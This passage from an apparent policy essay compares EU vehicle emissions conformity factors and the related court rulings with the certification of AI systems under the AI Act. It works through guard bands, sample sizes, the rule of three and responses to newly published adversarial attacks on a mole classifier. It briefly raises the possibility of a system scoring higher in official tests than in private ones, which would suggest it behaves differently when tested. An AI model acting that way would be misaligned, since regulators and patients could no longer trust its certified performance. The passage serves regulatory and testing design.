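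Giechaskiel and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), explain how that margin came about. In 2015 the JRC estimated that a road test was up to 30% more uncertain than a laboratory test. Ten percentage points came from the instruments for gas, exhaust flow and speed, and the other 20 from drift, a shift in the analyser's readings during the trip. Drift hardly matters in the laboratory, because technicians collect the exhaust in bags and measure it once, just after calibrating the analyser. The estimate assumed gradual drift and engines of up to 3 litres. The error could be greater with larger engines and sudden drift, so the margin became 50%.

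The first step therefore allowed 88 milligrams more than the legal limit. Of this, 24 milligrams came from the JRC's original estimate of measurement uncertainty, 16 covered large engines and unfavourable drift, and 48 gave manufacturers time to improve their cars.

A conformity factor works like a guard band that favours the manufacturer. If the analyser's errors are equally likely in both directions, a car that actually emits 120 milligrams has about an even chance of passing under the second factor, even though that is 50% over the legal limit.

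### The cities' challenge

Paris, Brussels and Madrid took the Commission to court because they wanted to be able to restrict traffic from polluting cars, and at first they won. *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris* (General Court of the European Union, 2018) explains that the Commission had no power to change the 80-milligram limit because it was an essential element of the legislation. Technical constraints might justify some adjustment, but with factors this large nobody could know whether a car met the Euro 6 limit. The court annulled the factors and left the rest of the road test in place. To avoid a legal gap, it kept the factors in force for up to twelve months after the appeal period ended or an appeal was dismissed.

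Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. They argued, among other things, that cars had to pass both tests, so even a lenient road test made approval harder than before. Bobek, who advised the Court of Justice on the case, accepted that the road test had probably improved matters in practice. But he compared it with the 80-milligram limit the law had set all along, not with manufacturers' past conduct. He argued that a test that is too lenient can change a limit without anyone amending the law.

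The Court of Justice didn't rule on this argument. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022), the regulation didn't directly concern the cities because they could still restrict traffic, so they had no right to challenge it. The factors therefore survived without a ruling on whether they were lawful.

The Commission had meanwhile asked the legislators to put the factors into the law itself. In September 2020, Parliament voted 485 to 169 (European Parliament, *Real Driving Emissions (RDE)*, 2020) for a version that would have ended the factors by 30 September 2022. The member states' governments objected that the portable analysers were still inaccurate. Parltrack, a database of EU legislation, lists the proposal as lapsed or withdrawn.

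### How the margin shrank

The Commission reduced the margin in steps, as set out in DieselNet's *EU*, a technical guide to the road test:

| Factor | NOx allowed on the road | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 168 mg/km | From September 2017 |
| 1.5 | 120 mg/km | Planned for January 2020, but replaced before it applied |
| 1.43 | 114 mg/km | From January 2020 |
| 1.10 | 88 mg/km | From September 2023 for new models |

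Better instruments explain only part of the drop in the margin from 50% to 10%, because the calculations also changed. The Commission halved the drift it allowed in an analyser, which gave manufacturers of measuring equipment a target and made a smaller margin possible. In 2021 the JRC lowered its estimate of the necessary margin from 32% to 23%. DieselNet's *JRC releases updated assessment on PEMS measurement uncertainty* (2021) attributes this partly to more accurate measurement of the exhaust flow in urban driving and partly to a new way of estimating the margin. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023) pairs the final 10% margin, which is lower than either estimate, with a new method for calculating the test result.

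The General Court's reasoning is only a guide for AI, because the Court of Justice set the judgment aside and Article 15 contains no figure that a lenient test could undermine. But a committee writing a standard could easily repeat the mistake of treating time to adapt as measurement error. Suppose it wants a minimum robust accuracy of 60% but knows that many current products reach only 50%. It could set the minimum at 60% and add a "tolerance" of ten points, or set 50% until 2030 and 60% afterwards, with a separate rule for measurement uncertainty. Both options let the same products pass at first, but only under the second can buyers see the accuracy actually required and when the concession ends.

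### A minimum of 60%

Suppose, then, that a standard requires a robust accuracy of at least 60% under a fixed reference attack, and that a laboratory tests the mole classifier on 1,000 photographs. To protect patients, the committee wants a classifier exactly at the minimum to have only a 5% chance of passing by luck. The laboratory must then add a one-sided guard band to the minimum:

pass mark = 60% + 1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 62.5%

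The factor is 1.645 because a normally distributed error exceeds 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time. The classifier needs at least 626 correct answers, rounded up to a whole photograph, so it passes with 630, or 63%.

The same score of 630 was one short of the pass mark in an earlier example, where the guard band was two standard uncertainties wide. If the committee allowed only a 1% chance of passing by luck, the pass mark would be 63.6% and the classifier would fail again. As with the soft-drinks cans, the chance to allow depends on the consequences of wrongly passing or wrongly failing a classifier, so a laboratory paid by the provider shouldn't choose it.

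The number of photographs matters as much. The table applies the 5% rule both when a provider has to prove that its product meets the minimum (second column) and when an authority has to prove that it doesn't (third column).

| Photographs | Provider needs at least | Authority needs at most | Does 63% pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68.1% | 51.9% | No |
| 500 | 63.6% | 56.4% | No |
| 1,000 | 62.5% | 57.5% | Yes |
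| 4,000 | 61.3% | 58.7% | Yes |
| 10,000 | 60.8% | 59.2% | Yes |

A measured robust accuracy of 63% passes if the test uses at least about 720 photographs, but 61% passes only with at least about 6,500. Providers whose classifiers score just above the minimum therefore have to pay for many more labelled photographs or build a better classifier. On 1,000 photographs, a classifier whose true robust accuracy is 63% fails 38% of the time, compared with about 5% for one at 65%.

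The guard band also removes a reason for providers to test on as few photographs as possible. Without it, a classifier with a true robust accuracy of 57% would have a 31% chance of passing by scoring 60% or more on 100 photographs, but almost no chance on 10,000, so its provider would prefer the smaller test. With the guard band, the chance of passing on 100 photographs falls to about 1%.

A standard also needs a rule for repeated tests. If a classifier is exactly at the minimum and its provider may take the test ten times with new photographs, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The standard could require providers to register each test before it starts and to combine all the results.

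All these figures cover only the random error from the choice of photographs. The margin for cars was similarly limited, since it covered error from the equipment but not variation between trips.

### When the authority has to prove a breach

Once a provider benefits from the presumption of conformity, an authority needs evidence of a breach to take the product off the market. With 1,000 photographs, a result between 57.5% and 62.5% proves neither compliance nor a breach, so a measurement of 59% gives the authority little more than a reason for suspicion.

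The authority can test again with more photographs. If the result is still 59% on 10,000 photographs, the authority has proved its case, because the threshold is then 59.2%. But doctors would have to label those photographs, and the authority would have to find patients who agree to share them. A standard could ease this by requiring the provider to help pay for a larger test whenever a first test falls below the minimum.

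The emissions case suggests another way to share the burden of proof. The Commission complained that the General Court had made it justify its factors, when the cities should have had to prove them unlawful. Bobek disagreed, writing that once the cities had presented a plausible case, the Commission had to rebut it in detail. If a court took the same approach to the mole classifier, an authority's result of 55% might be enough to require an answer from the provider. The provider could show, for example, that half of the photographs came from a camera its instructions exclude, but pointing to the certificate would not be enough. Bobek was writing about a challenge to a regulation, though, and courts may treat a product differently.

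The authority may also find it easier to disprove a provider's own claim than to prove a breach of the minimum. Carmakers can declare a lower maximum for their cars' road emissions than the law requires. According to DieselNet, if the cars later exceed the declared value plus the margin but stay within the legal maximum, the manufacturer must still take corrective action. Suppose the provider of the mole classifier advertises 70%, and the authority measures 64% on 1,000 photographs. The classifier meets the legal minimum, but the authority has disproved the advertised figure, because the result is below the cutoff of about 67.6% under the 5% rule.

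### Tests without a single failure

For some systems, a regulator may prefer to limit how often an attack succeeds, for example to 1% of attempts against the complete system. A laboratory may then see no successful attack at all, which doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The laboratory can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate for which this chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small p gives:

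p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the rule of three, a laboratory needs about 300 attempts without a success to support a claim of at most 1%, 3,000 for 0.1%, and 30,000 for 0.01%. One success among the 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%, and the laboratory would need roughly 475 attempts with no more than one success to support the 1% claim.

The attempts must be independent. In the earlier example of fake fingerprints, with ten attempts for each of 15 people, a test with no successes gives an upper bound on the success rate of 2% if all 150 attempts are independent, but 18% if only the number of people matters.

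More fundamentally, the rule applies only to attacks drawn the same way as those in the test. Suppose one in 10,000 sticker designs makes the mole classifier overlook a suspicious mole every time. A laboratory that tries 300 random designs has a 97% chance of finding none that works, and it can then correctly report that at most 1% of random designs succeed. But an attacker can search for a design that works and post it online, and it will succeed every time someone uses it.

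The rule is therefore useful where the attacker has few options, or where the laboratory's attempts resemble those of a known group of attackers. It can support a claim such as "fewer than 1% of printed photographs of this type fool the system", but not a claim that fewer than 1% of determined attackers will succeed.

### When a better attack appears

Suppose the mole classifier passes in 2028 with 63% robust accuracy, and a year later someone publishes an attack that reduces this to 53%. The classifier has not changed, but the AI Act's rules on new assessments deal mainly with cases where the product changes.

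Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A new attack doesn't trigger a new assessment because it doesn't change the system, but retraining the classifier to resist the attack might. Leaving the weakness alone could then be less work than fixing it. The provider can avoid a new assessment by describing in its original documentation how it will retrain and retest the system, because planned changes don't count as substantial modifications.

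After a system is sold, Article 72 requires its provider to collect and analyse data on how it performs, and to use that data to check whether it still complies. If the provider has reason to think it doesn't, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Neither article specifies whether a published attack counts as such a reason, or how quickly the provider must test the system against it. A standard could give providers, say, 30 days to test their systems against any new attack that the standard's maintainers have confirmed.

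Whether 53% breaches the law depends on whether the system is judged by the state of the art when it was put on the market or by the current one. The AI Act ties its requirements to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and EU product law usually judges a product by the rules in force when the manufacturer put it on the market, which would favour the provider. But the Act also requires an appropriate level of robustness and cybersecurity "throughout their lifecycle", which would mean little if a system had to withstand only attacks known when it was sold. The Act is probably best read as requiring the provider to respond to new attacks, but not to meet every higher standard that later products achieve.

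Under Article 44, certificates from notified bodies last at most five years for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as the mole classifier, and four years for systems in Annex III. A notified body can extend them after a reassessment. It must suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, unless the provider corrects the problem in time.

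Many systems, however, have no certificate that could expire. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, note that the procedure for Annex III systems outside biometrics doesn't involve a notified body. Nobody therefore issues a certificate or has to reassess the system after four years. Unless the provider changes the system, its original assessment can remain the only one until an authority decides to examine it.

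### How EUCC handles the same problem

EUCC, the scheme that covers smart cards, normally issues certificates for at most five years. If the threats change but the product doesn't, the certificate's holder can ask for a reassessment. The laboratory reuses earlier results that still hold and concentrates on the parts of the evaluation that the new threat affects, especially the vulnerability analysis. The certification body can then confirm the certificate, withdraw it, or replace it with one that has a different scope or a new expiry date.

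This works well for graded certificates, because a new attack often reduces the effort needed to break a product without making the product useless. A card that no longer resists the strongest attackers may still be good enough for a lower-risk use. With a single pass mark, such as a minimum of 60%, the mole classifier can only keep its pass or lose it.

EUCC also requires certificate holders to look for vulnerabilities and analyse their impact. An AI standard could include the same duty fairly easily. For hiring or credit systems, though, someone other than the provider would have to do the certification body's job, since the provider would otherwise decide whether its own product still passes.

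### Tests with version numbers and expiry dates

One solution is to give each test a version and an expiry date. The mole classifier's report would then read "63% under version 2028, valid for new sales until the end of 2030". After that date, the figure would still be correct, because it describes one fixed procedure, but it would no longer count as evidence of compliance. The standard's maintainers would add stronger attacks to each new version.

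To show what a new version of the test attack changes, its maintainers could run the old and new versions on a standing collection of older classifiers. Suppose most classifiers lose less than a percentage point of accuracy under the new version, but those that add random noise lose 20. Providers of ordinary classifiers could then apply their existing results to the new version with little extra testing, while providers of noisy ones would know that they have to retest at once. The comparison would also help a committee adjust the pass mark, because a minimum of 60% accuracy is stricter under a stronger attack.

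Car regulation shows how new requirements can be phased in. *Euro 6e* (Dornoff, 2022) describes rules that applied to newly approved models from September 2023 and to all new cars a year later. Manufacturers of existing models could declare that they met the new requirements instead of repeating the approval tests, which saved them a lot of work. For an AI system, such a declaration would be weak evidence if nobody had run the new attack.

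Expiry dates can't replace checks during use. When the Commission introduced the road test, it acknowledged in *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016) that one approval test can't cover all traffic and weather conditions. Cars therefore have to keep meeting the limits for five years or 100,000 kilometres. Authorities and qualified independent testers can check them, and according to Dornoff, a failure in an independent test leads to the same remedies as one found by the approval authority. Independent non-profit testers also get the manufacturer's earlier road-test reports free within ten days. The equivalent for AI would be to keep an exact copy of the certified version, the test software and the altered photographs where outside testers can use them.

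Newer rules also separate the search for cheating from checks against the ordinary limit. The Euro 7 standard has applied to new car models since 29 November 2026. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1706* (2025), authorities looking for manipulation should vary their tests and compare the results with special thresholds instead of the emission limits, to see whether the car behaves differently when it detects a test. An AI authority could do the same with unpublished photographs and attacks. If a classifier scores 75% in the official test and 62% in a similar private one, it still exceeds the minimum, but the 13-point gap is worth investigating.

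The argument for legal certainty is that providers need to know what they have to build. Designing, training and assessing a medical product takes years, and a provider can't plan for an attack that doesn't exist yet. If any new paper could immediately make products illegal, some companies would leave the market and others might try to discourage research on attacks. The European Commission made a related argument after losing in the General Court. Its *Explanatory Memorandum* proposed restoring the conformity factors partly to protect approvals already granted and manufacturers that had designed their cars around those factors.

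Certainty for manufacturers also harms other people. In the emissions case, city residents had to breathe the additional exhaust for as long as the cars stayed on the road. Excess emissions are hard to fix after a car is sold, but a provider can often update a classifier within weeks. Long protection is therefore harder to justify for software, at least where the provider can deliver updates and the retraining doesn't reduce accuracy.

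Fixed dates are reasonable when attacks improve gradually, because providers can prepare. They are much harder to defend when anyone can download a program that defeats a product already in use. A standard could therefore combine normal expiry dates with an emergency procedure. An independent body would confirm that the attack works on the certified version and estimate how much effort repeating it takes. If a layman can repeat it in minutes, the provider would have to restrict access, warn users or supply a fix within days, even if the certificate had three years left. If the attack needs the classifier's parameters and nobody outside the company has them, the provider could wait for the next version of the test.
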